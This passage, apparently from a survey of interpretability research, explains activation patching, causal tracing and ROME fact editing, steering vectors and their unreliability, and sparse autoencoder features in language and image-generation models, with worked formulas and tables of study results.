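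Layers and positions form a grid, and an experimenter can patch the vector in any cell. A ten-token prompt in a model with 32 layers has 320 cells, each containing a few thousand numbers. Patches at two edges of the grid are bound to work, so the informative results come from the cells in between. At one edge, the vector at the last position after the last layer determines the prediction by itself, so copying it always transfers the answer. At the other edge, copying the starting vectors of the words that differ has the same effect as typing the other prompt.

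### One pair of prompts

In one such patch, Lincroft and colleagues took the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 in the run on their Eiffel Tower prompt and copied it into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". They also read the vector with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early to turn an intermediate vector into a ranking of words. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Reading the vector alone would therefore have suggested the wrong answer, presumably because later layers still had to combine it with the words "in the city of".

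A restoration score measures how much a patch achieves. Suppose that the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and 0.02 after the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). With the patch, the Colosseum run gives it 0.68. The score is the patched run's gain divided by the gap between the other two:

(P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted) = (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75.

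The patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration, though a patch can score more than 1. The score can make a weak effect look strong. If the clean run gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.05, a patch that raised it from 0.02 to 0.04 would score 0.67.

Patching locates different parts of a model depending on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with variations on "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that register the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact about the landmark to give. They therefore warn that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

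The direction of the patch also matters. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. An experimenter who only restored components would therefore credit the neuron and miss the head. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run would show that the model needs both.

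A variant called path patching restores only the signal passing from one component to another, which can reveal how the parts work together. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 to find 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The result shows what the heads do as well as where they are, but only for one narrow task in a small model.

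### Where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a language model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject (here, "The Space Needle") lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the clean activations one token and layer at a time.

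Restoring the vector at the last position of the prompt helped, as expected. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points, which was more surprising because the model makes its prediction several words later. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

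They tested the idea by changing weights. Their method, ROME, treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. If k is the key for "Space Needle" and v is a value that makes the model answer "Paris", ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C describes the keys that the layer usually receives and Λ is a vector that makes Ŵk equal v. The formula inserts the new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this as further evidence that the middle layers store such facts.

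### Locating a fact and editing it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that place should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, and the edits worked even though tracing placed many of these facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

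Hase and colleagues also found that which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 94.8%.

This comparison left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures in the last layer. But the result also held when there was more left to explain. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact, where the fact's location ought to matter most. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same situation as tracing itself.

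Edits may work in so many places because every layer adds to the same sum, the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues measured directly that restoring a certain activation made the correct answer more likely, so the causal result of their tracing still holds. But showing where information takes effect during a run doesn't establish where the weights store it. *Weight Patching* (2026) also distinguishes these two locations, and compares the weights of two models to look for the source. In the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, though, the layer that Basu and colleagues found by tracing was also the one where their edits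 worked.

The tracing effect depends on the method. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a model can still recover the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of corruption and of score can change which parts of the model appear to matter. It also suggests that some kinds of corruption may push a model into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

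### Patches built from a formula

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) calculated their patches from an explicit description of a sentence instead of copying activations whose meaning they did not know.

They assume that the model represents a sentence as a set of roles, such as subject and object, each with a filler, such as "linguist" or "student". Each role has a vector r and each filler a vector f. The outer product f ⊗ r, which multiplies every number in f by every number in r, binds a filler to its role. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 1) gives 3, 1, 6 and 2. The sum of these products, Σ f_i ⊗ r_i, represents the whole sentence. Unlike a plain sum of word vectors, it distinguishes "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor".

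One of their prompts is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Another has "actor" in place of "linguist". If the assumption is right, the activations in the two runs differ by

W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject),

where W is a matrix that converts the products into the model's own activations. Zhang and McCoy fitted W and the vectors to each layer. They then took a real activation from one run, subtracted the predicted difference, and used the result in place of the activation from the other run.

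The calculated patches worked almost exactly like ordinary ones. In OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the restoration scores from the two kinds of patch had a correlation of at least 0.9998 each time, across all layers and 14 token positions, and differed by about 0.001 on average. Many combinations of layer and position probably have no effect with either kind of patch, which makes close agreement easier to reach. But the calculated patches also reproduced the size of the effects and their shift from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones.

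This is strong evidence against the translation claim for these sentences, because Zhang and McCoy could specify a change in ordinary terms (make the subject an actor instead of a linguist) and calculate a patch that produced it. But they supplied the roles themselves, and every sentence followed one template, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. When they fitted the formula to the activations at the full stop after each sentence, it explained just over 60% of the variation in at least one of the three models. The patches work despite the unexplained variation because each one starts from a real activation and changes only the subject.

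### Conflicting meanings in code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to investigate a common mistake that language models make when the names or comments in code conflict with what the code does. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In the first version, the names and comments match the code. In the second, a name or comment is misleading, such as "odd" where it should be "even". In the third, the code has changed but the names and comments have not. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted what each function would return. The conflicts reduced the share of correct answers by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers followed the misleading words.

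Abdelsalam and colleagues then patched activations in both directions between the matching and conflicting versions, making 720 comparisons. The median of the best restoration scores was 1.01 at the changed words, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last position, around layers 23 to 26. Both sites are near the edges of the grid, where a patch has to succeed. Around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens carried part of the difference, with a median score of 0.52. In one function that tests whether a number is odd or even, this token was the 0 in the test. At least half of the comparisons had no more than one such token.

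The figure of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens that scored at least 0.3 and used the best layer for each. They also kept only pairs of functions that caused a conflict in at least one of the models. Still, the results show that information about the conflict passes through a few places on its way to the answer. The results do not explain why a model follows the comment instead of the code, and the researchers present them as a guide to where others should look.

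### How to make a steering vector

A patch transfers an activation between two particular runs, whereas a steering vector should work on any prompt. The usual recipe starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which displays the behaviour in question. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness: would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week? The experimenter runs the model once with the letter for 10 dollars filled in and once with the letter for 100, and subtracts the second activation at that letter from the first. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

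v = (1/n) Σ [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)],

where a is the activation at the chosen layer, x_i is a question, y_i⁺ is the answer that displays the behaviour and y_i⁻ is the other answer. Haas and colleagues used the same kind of average to find directions for glasses and smiles in the h-space. The multiple of v that the experimenter adds during steering is called its strength.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

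In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this recipe on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with 40 sets of questions. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that displays the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this with the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

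The slopes varied widely from question to question. Every set included questions with a negative slope, which is the wrong direction, and in several sets almost half of the questions had one. An average over each set would have hidden this.

The format of the questions was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues computed each vector from questions in which "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often, but some vectors still worked better when the behaviour's answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Many also worked better for "Yes" than for "No". In some datasets these biases explained much of the variation, so part of the effect of a vector named after a character trait may come from the letter that labels the answer.

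Some behaviours hardly responded. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been poor, that no single direction represents the behaviour, or that what people regard as one behaviour is several inside the model. The last possibility would give the translation claim limited support, because the human concept would not match the model's own divisions.

Most steering vectors that worked on the original questions also worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, though usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This limits their usefulness, since people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't already show.

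### What predicts failure

Braun looked for the reasons in the geometry of the activations, using 36 of these sets and Llama 2 7B. Each vector came from 250 questions, and Braun tested it on 500 others. About a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

One predictor was how well the individual differences agreed in direction. The steering vector is their average, so if they point in many directions, it represents few of them well. Braun measured the cosine between each difference and the vector and found that sets with a higher average cosine had larger effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the answer the wrong way.

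The other predictor was how clearly the activations for the two answers separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the two averages along the vector and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Sets with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

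For the sets that were hard to steer, Braun found other directions along which the two groups barely overlapped. This is only weak evidence of another case in which a model's activations contain a distinction that an intervention fails to use, because Braun fitted and tested the directions on the same 1,000 activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always divide 1,000 points into two groups, whatever their labels.

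Better examples did not solve the problem. Braun computed vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, the cosine between two vectors ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86. Yet all seven types worked about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So a vector that changes a behaviour is not necessarily the only direction that does. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple to control some behaviours.

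*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. In a comparison of five behaviours, only one was steered most accurately by its own vector. For one of the others, the best vector had a cosine of −0.42 with the behaviour's own vector, so the two pointed in partly opposite directions. Because of such results, it is still hard to infer what a vector represents from its effect.

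### Which behaviours researchers have traced

The experiments cover few behaviours, and in several of them the choice of prompts favoured clear results.

| Study | Behaviour | Prompts | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Recalling a fact | 1,000 statements | Facts that link a named subject to one answer |
| Hase and colleagues | Recalling and editing a fact | 652 statements | Facts the model already completed correctly |
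| Zhang and McCoy | Naming a sentence's subject | One template, 77 occupations, 5 verbs | Built to have known roles |
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | Predicting what code returns | 45 functions in three versions | Written to cause a conflict |
| Tan and colleagues | Traits and opinions | 40 sets, mostly of 1,000 questions | Earlier test sets plus a random selection |
| Braun | Traits and opinions | 36 sets, 500 test questions each | Matched to Tan and colleagues |

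Tan and colleagues chose many of their behaviours at random, so their failure rates are better evidence about coverage than a high restoration score on prompts selected for a clear contrast. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because one fixed steering vector has to work on hundreds of new questions, while a patch only has to transfer the difference between two runs.

The largest models in these six studies have about 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models. Testing every component separately takes one run per component, which requires more and more computation as models grow. Faster methods estimate the effects first, so only the most promising patches need a full test. Van Duijn and colleagues expect that only automated methods will make models with a trillion parameters fully transparent.

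The patching and steering results in these studies also concern short answers, such as a city, an occupation, a returned value or a letter, partly because a restoration score needs a definite answer whose probability can rise or fall. Lincroft and colleagues saw the same constraint when they taught the logit lens to philosophy students. One student wanted to study rhyme, but the model continued the first prompt with a common word that did not rhyme, and the student had to rewrite the prompt to get the intended contrast. At most points in a paragraph there is no single correct next word, and each new token changes the input for the next run. Results for short answers therefore do not show how a changed activation affects a longer text.

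## How much of a generator sparse features account for

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started from a concept, such as a tree, a smile or a city, and searched the network for whatever represents it. This method can only find concepts people already have words for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the activations instead and produce a list of features, which people then try to name. Because the list has a definite length, it also seems to give researchers a total against which to measure how much they have explained.

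### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished generator, whose own weights stay fixed. It rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_m f_m.

Each f is the direction of one feature and has as many numbers as h. The coefficient s in front of it is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the coefficients and a decoder adds up the sum:

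s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b))) and h′ = W_dec s + b.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the features. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimize the error ‖h − h′‖². Some versions leave out TopK and add a penalty for every active feature.

For example, a dictionary for vectors of two numbers might have the entries (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), with b = 0. The vector (2.2, 1.6) is exactly 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8). If k is 1, the closest approximation is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which is 0.8 away from the vector.

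This dictionary, like real ones, has more entries than the vectors have numbers. Researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, and it would explain why single units often respond to unrelated things.

The features are learned without labels such as "tree" or "smile", so they don't depend on a list of concepts fixed in advance. People still choose the layer, the dictionary size and k, and must name the features that result.

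To steer with a feature, the experimenter usually adds its direction to the original h rather than to the reconstruction h′. This keeps the SAE's errors from damaging the picture, but it also leaves in place everything the SAE failed to capture. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the dictionary accounts for the rest of the picture.

The usual measure of how much a dictionary captures is explained variance,

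EV = 1 − Var(h − h′) / Var(h).

Suppose that picture brightness accounts for 99% of the variance in a layer and whether a person is smiling accounts for 1%. A dictionary with a single feature for brightness explains 99% of the variance but doesn't capture smiling, even though a single feature for smiling could give people control over smiles while explaining only 1%.

### Features that nobody selected

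In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) carried out the first detailed study of SAE features inside a text-to-image model, SDXL Turbo. Eleven blocks of layers bring the prompt into the model's U-Net. They switched off each block in turn, judged by eye that four mattered most, and trained an SAE on what each of the four adds to the picture's activations. The main SAEs have 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers.

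They then measured the average quality of the features instead of displaying only the best ones. In the block just before the bottleneck, pictures that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for pictures that activated the same neuron, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. So a typical feature stands for something more specific than a typical neuron.

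For this block, Surkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature from the pictures that activated it. They then gave the generator an empty prompt and turned on only the feature they were testing in that block. The resulting pictures matched the captions with a CLIP score of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the captions themselves. A single feature therefore closed a little over half the gap between those two scores. GPT-4o wrote the captions without seeing the empty-prompt pictures, so the labels came before the test, as a test of the translation claim requires. This is broader evidence than one unit for trees, though it depends on how well CLIP measures the match between a picture and a caption.

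The captions were less reliable in the opposite direction. On average, a feature was active in 60% of the pictures made from the 100 prompts closest to its caption, compared with 6% of those made from random prompts. Some of the captions were probably imprecise, and the generator doesn't always follow its prompt.

In the other three blocks the effects were subtler and GPT-4o's captions were unsatisfactory. The bottleneck was the hardest to interpret. In Schaerf's swaps, the layers at and just after the bottleneck had much of the control over SDXL's picture. But a swap replaces all of a layer's activations, while adjusting a feature changes them along one direction.

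Surkov and colleagues also transferred features between runs on prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the animal is a bunny or a pig. They started with 450 pairs of prompts, 50 in each of nine categories, and kept 296 after discarding those in which a picture lacked the intended content or the software outlined it wrongly. For a given amount of change to the picture, features brought it closer to the new prompt in eight categories than did neurons or plain steering, which transfers the activations without decomposing them. The exception was removing objects, which sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. Plain steering was also highly effective, but features gave finer control.

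### Features at different denoising steps

SDXL Turbo can make a picture in one step, but when generation takes more steps, a feature's effect may change from one step to another. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other networks to outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the region where it was active overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5, ten times the threshold that Bau and colleagues used for GAN units.

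At the first step, features at the bottleneck predicted where objects would appear with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's prediction still contained nothing recognisable. To test whether these features also control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine ten kinds of object, including dogs, apples and cars, to a chosen quarter of the picture. To test control over style, they added one of three features per stage, such as one for a cartoon look, on 1,000 prompts.

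| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer match with the style | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would put 25% of objects in the right quarter, so only the early edits clearly worked. The early edits were also stronger, with a setting of 4,000 compared with 400 for the middle ones, although even the weaker edits distorted the picture in the middle stage. The style scores are easier to achieve than they look, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success and a meaningless change might raise it about half the time. The middle stage still had the highest success rate and the largest average rise.

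The same picture therefore has to be explained differently at different steps. Testing layout features only at the middle step would have suggested that they have almost no causal role, even though their activations predict the final layout better at that step than at the first.

These SAEs used only 10 or 20 features at each position and explained between 36% and 78% of the variance, depending on the block, the step and whether the model was using the prompt. Some features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. If so, part of the dictionary reflects how the SAE was trained rather than how the generator works.

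### When most of the dictionary is dead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain much of the variance in a generator's activations even when few of its features are useful. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found a clear case in FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. Standard training left more than 99% of the SAE's features dead, meaning that they were hardly ever active, yet such an SAE could explain more than 60% of the variance. FLUX's activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions, so fewer than 1,000 live features were enough for an adequate reconstruction.

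Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%. It also made reconstruction errors in directions that had varied little count as much as errors in directions that had varied a lot, so explained variance can't be compared before and after the rescaling.

Shabalin and colleagues could steer FLUX with the new features, but usually only when the prompt was related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed pictures generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. A feature's name should therefore come with the conditions under which the feature has the named effect. Similarly, the door units in the church GAN produced doors on walls but not in the sky.

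### Starting from names again

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, argue that unsupervised features seldom line up with single concepts in images, because a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on bottleneck activations and then reintroduced a list of concepts. For each concept, they trained a matrix W and a constant c to turn the SAE's activations s into a shift of the bottleneck,

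Δh = W s + c,

until CLIP judged that the shift produced, say, a smile. They ranked the features by the size of their weights in W. Then they tested how well the top features detect the concept and how cleanly the top feature alone produces it. The measure of precision is the change in the target attribute divided by the average change in unrelated ones.

| Concept | Detection with 1 feature | Detection with 16 features | Precision of the edit with 1 feature |
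|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 99.3% | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 81.8% | 1.06 |
| Young | 65.5% | 85.5% | 1.82 |
| Beard | 75.7% | 92.9% | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 93.8% | 1.39 |

Random guessing would be right about each concept 50% of the time. He et al. describe the results with 16 features as above 93% for every concept, but three of the five results are lower. The edits, tested on 32 faces per concept, were more precise than those of five other methods. But the edit for big noses changed the nose barely more than it changed the average unrelated attribute.

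Using more features improved detection but made the edits less precise, so the best set of features for recognising a concept differs from the best set for producing it. The experiment also shares a weakness with the shifts that Kwon and colleagues trained, because W learned whatever shift met the CLIP objective, whether or not the generator makes smiles that way by itself.

### What 150 dictionaries contain

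All these results depend on a few dictionaries, and another choice of layer or training method might have given different results. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 150 dictionaries for two diffusion transformers that make a picture in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. At each of five layers per model, they trained three types of SAE, each with five ways of preparing the activations or starting the training. Each dictionary has 18,432 features, 16 times the number of dimensions in the activation vectors.

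Besides explained variance, they recorded utilisation and visual-evidence coverage. Utilisation is the share of a dictionary's features that were active at least once in the latest 256,000 training vectors. Visual-evidence coverage is the share with enough example pictures to judge what the feature responds to. They estimated it by sampling 184 features per dictionary and counting those active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures. This is weaker than causal coverage, because a feature can count without anyone intervening on it.

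| Generator and layer | Type of SAE | Explained variance | Utilisation | Visual-evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 2 | TopK | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, 2 | TopK | 99.56% | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 26 | JumpReLU | 93.64% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 26 | TopK, centred | 94.50% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, 26 | TopK, centred | 85.37% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

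JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold that it must exceed to count as active. In a centred SAE, b starts at the average activation instead of zero.

In the first row, about 276 of the 18,432 features produced a nearly perfect reconstruction, and only one of the 184 sampled features had enough examples. The two dictionaries for layer 26 of Nitro-1-PixArt explain almost the same share of variance, but one had recently used 1.5% of its features and the other had used all of them. In all 30 matched comparisons, the dictionary for layer 26 explained less variance than the one for layer 2 and used more of its features.

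Centring increased utilisation in every comparison. A different starting point for b can bring many more features into use, so a dictionary with few live features doesn't prove that the generator has few concepts at that layer.

The share of features with enough evidence also depends on how many pictures the researchers examine. When Xu and colleagues built a searchable index of features for layer 14, they again required 64 examples, but looked for them in 10,000 pictures. For a centred TopK dictionary on Nitro-1-PixArt, the share rose from 52.2% to 98.7%. The features were the same, but the rarer ones had more pictures in which to appear.

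### One feature for each edit

Xu and colleagues used this index to find features for steering. They represented each feature by the average SigLIP vector of its 64 best examples, weighted by how active the feature was in each. SigLIP is a CLIP-type model, so a phrase can retrieve the feature with the closest average. Searching for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general, so they also used a second method, contrastive retrieval, which subtracted the vector for "dress" and searched for what remained.

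They tested both methods on 100 concepts in five categories, including colour, material and texture. Each concept had ten prompts, for 1,000 cases in total. Five of the prompts left the attribute open, and five specified a competing one, such as a green dress when the target was red. In each case they added one feature's direction to the target object's activations at every denoising step, and kept the prompt and noise the same. They scored each case by how much the SigLIP similarity between the object and the target phrase rose.

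For comparison, they also computed a direction from paired pictures, one generated from the original prompt and one from a prompt that asked for the change. They subtracted the object's average activations in the first run from those in the second, much as Haas and colleagues did for glasses and smiles, and applied the resulting direction in the same way as the features. The best dictionary for SANA-Sprint raised the score by 0.0334, which is 86% of the 0.0388 gain from the paired direction. The best dictionary reached 78% for Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% for SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the ratios were 79% for SANA-Sprint, 69% for Nitro-1-PixArt and 82% for SANA.

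The 86% compares one edit with another, so it doesn't measure how much of the generator, or even of the picture, the features account for. For each retrieval method, the 1,000 cases can involve at most 1,000 of a dictionary's 18,432 features (5.4%), and probably involve far fewer because the ten cases for each concept have the same target.

The scores are also biased upward, because Xu and colleagues made each edit at ten strengths and counted only the highest score. If an edit had no real effect and its score fluctuated around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten independent attempts would still average about 0.015. The true bias is probably smaller, because pictures made at neighbouring strengths resemble one another, but someone who had to fix a single strength in advance would get weaker results.

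The paired direction also had ten attempts, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the bias from the ratio. If the true gains were 0.020 and 0.030, the ratio would be 67%, but an upward bias of 0.010 in both would raise it to 75%. SigLIP scores were also used both to choose the feature and its strength and to measure the result, so a picture that scored well on SigLIP without looking right to people would count as a success.

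On SANA-Sprint, contrastive retrieval gave an average gain of 0.0306, compared with 0.0218 when the search used the whole phrase. Both methods had the same ten attempts, so hindsight can't explain the difference, which must come from the features they selected. Contrastive retrieval scored higher in all 45 such comparisons, but it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues suppressed ten artistic styles that a classifier could recognise reliably, using one feature for each. With the best dictionary for SANA-Sprint, the classifier no longer recognised the target style in 53.8% of pictures, compared with 3.5% when they applied the edit meant for a different style. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. This comparison with a mismatched edit, which the main benchmark lacked, shows that the effect depended on the particular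 feature. However, the results varied by style and model. On SANA-Sprint the method suppressed mosaics well and hardly affected neon lines, and on Nitro-1-PixArt it was the other way round.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The best-known feature comes from a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in 2024, reports that this feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Because the same feature detected the bridge and made the model talk about it, detecting and producing looked like a single property.

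Xu and colleagues report that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering. This success is less surprising because the features were chosen for that effect, so a fair test needs prompts that were not used to choose them.

The distinction between what activates a feature and what the feature does applies to images too. Xu and colleagues retrieved features by what activates them, and suggest that side effects outside the target object depend on how a feature's direction affects later layers. They also found that a single feature, used only for detection, separated pictures with and without nudity almost perfectly, scoring 0.980 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

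Features are not the most effective way to steer language models either. In the 2025 benchmark *AxBench*, steering with SAE features did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than simple baselines. The comparison with prompting is weak evidence about whether people can understand latent space, because a prompt works without anyone knowing what happens inside the model. The comparison with the simple baselines is more informative because they include directions computed from labelled examples. If such a direction controls a concept better than the corresponding feature does, the feature may not match the concept as people use it.

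### Tracing how features affect one another

Showing that a feature both detects and produces a concept does not show what activates it. An attribution graph traces the feature back to earlier ones. Each earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight, which researchers calculate from the network with its attention pattern held fixed for that run. In the FLUX.1 graphs of *DifFRACT*, the target feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions from the prompt, the noisy picture, all earlier features and an error term, apart from a constant. The sum is exact only because the error term covers everything that the graph's substitute layers, called transcoders, fail to reproduce.

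A graph for a feature in the picture has about 10,000 nodes before simplification. The researchers merge nodes for the same feature at different positions, then keep the features that carry 80% of the influence. In their exploratory work, they inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and examined 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded, which makes the selection less biased.

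Each graph explains only one feature at one block, position and step. The 150 graphs cover 16 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1. For a single picture with 1,024 positions and four denoising steps, those 16 blocks give 16 × 1,024 × 4 = 65,536 combinations of block, position and step, and more than one feature can be active at each. Neighbouring positions often perform similar computations, so not every combination needs its own graph, but 150 graphs are still a small sample.

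Anthropic researchers had applied the method to a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. That fraction depends on what they judged satisfying and which prompts they chose.

### Four denominators

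The figures in these studies are shares of different things.

| Share of | Example | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | One dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt | 99.97% | Whether people can name the features |
| Features | The same dictionary, features in recent use | 1.5% | How much each feature affects the picture |
| Tests of chosen concepts | Pictures in ten styles, style no longer recognised | 53.8% | Concepts that nobody tested |
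| Prompts | Attribution graphs for a language model | About 25% | The rest of the mechanism behind each answer |

Sparse features can account for a large share of the variance in a generator's activations but only a small share of its features, because variance gives the most weight to whatever changes most, which may be of little interest to people. They may also explain only a small share of prompts despite accounting for much of the variance, since a small change in the activations can decide an answer. *SAEBench*, a 2025 benchmark for language models, found that better reconstruction and sparsity scores did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

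But a high share of features may only mean that the dictionary was small or the standard lenient. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used a strict standard. It compared 491,520 features of DINOv2, a network that encodes images and doesn't generate them, with the categories of WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Only 479 features, about 0.1%, matched a category almost exactly, though that was far more than the 6 matches among 491,520 random directions. Many of the others may still have a clear meaning that isn't a WordNet category, like the white bars that people recognised in a GAN unit although the segmentation network had no label for them.

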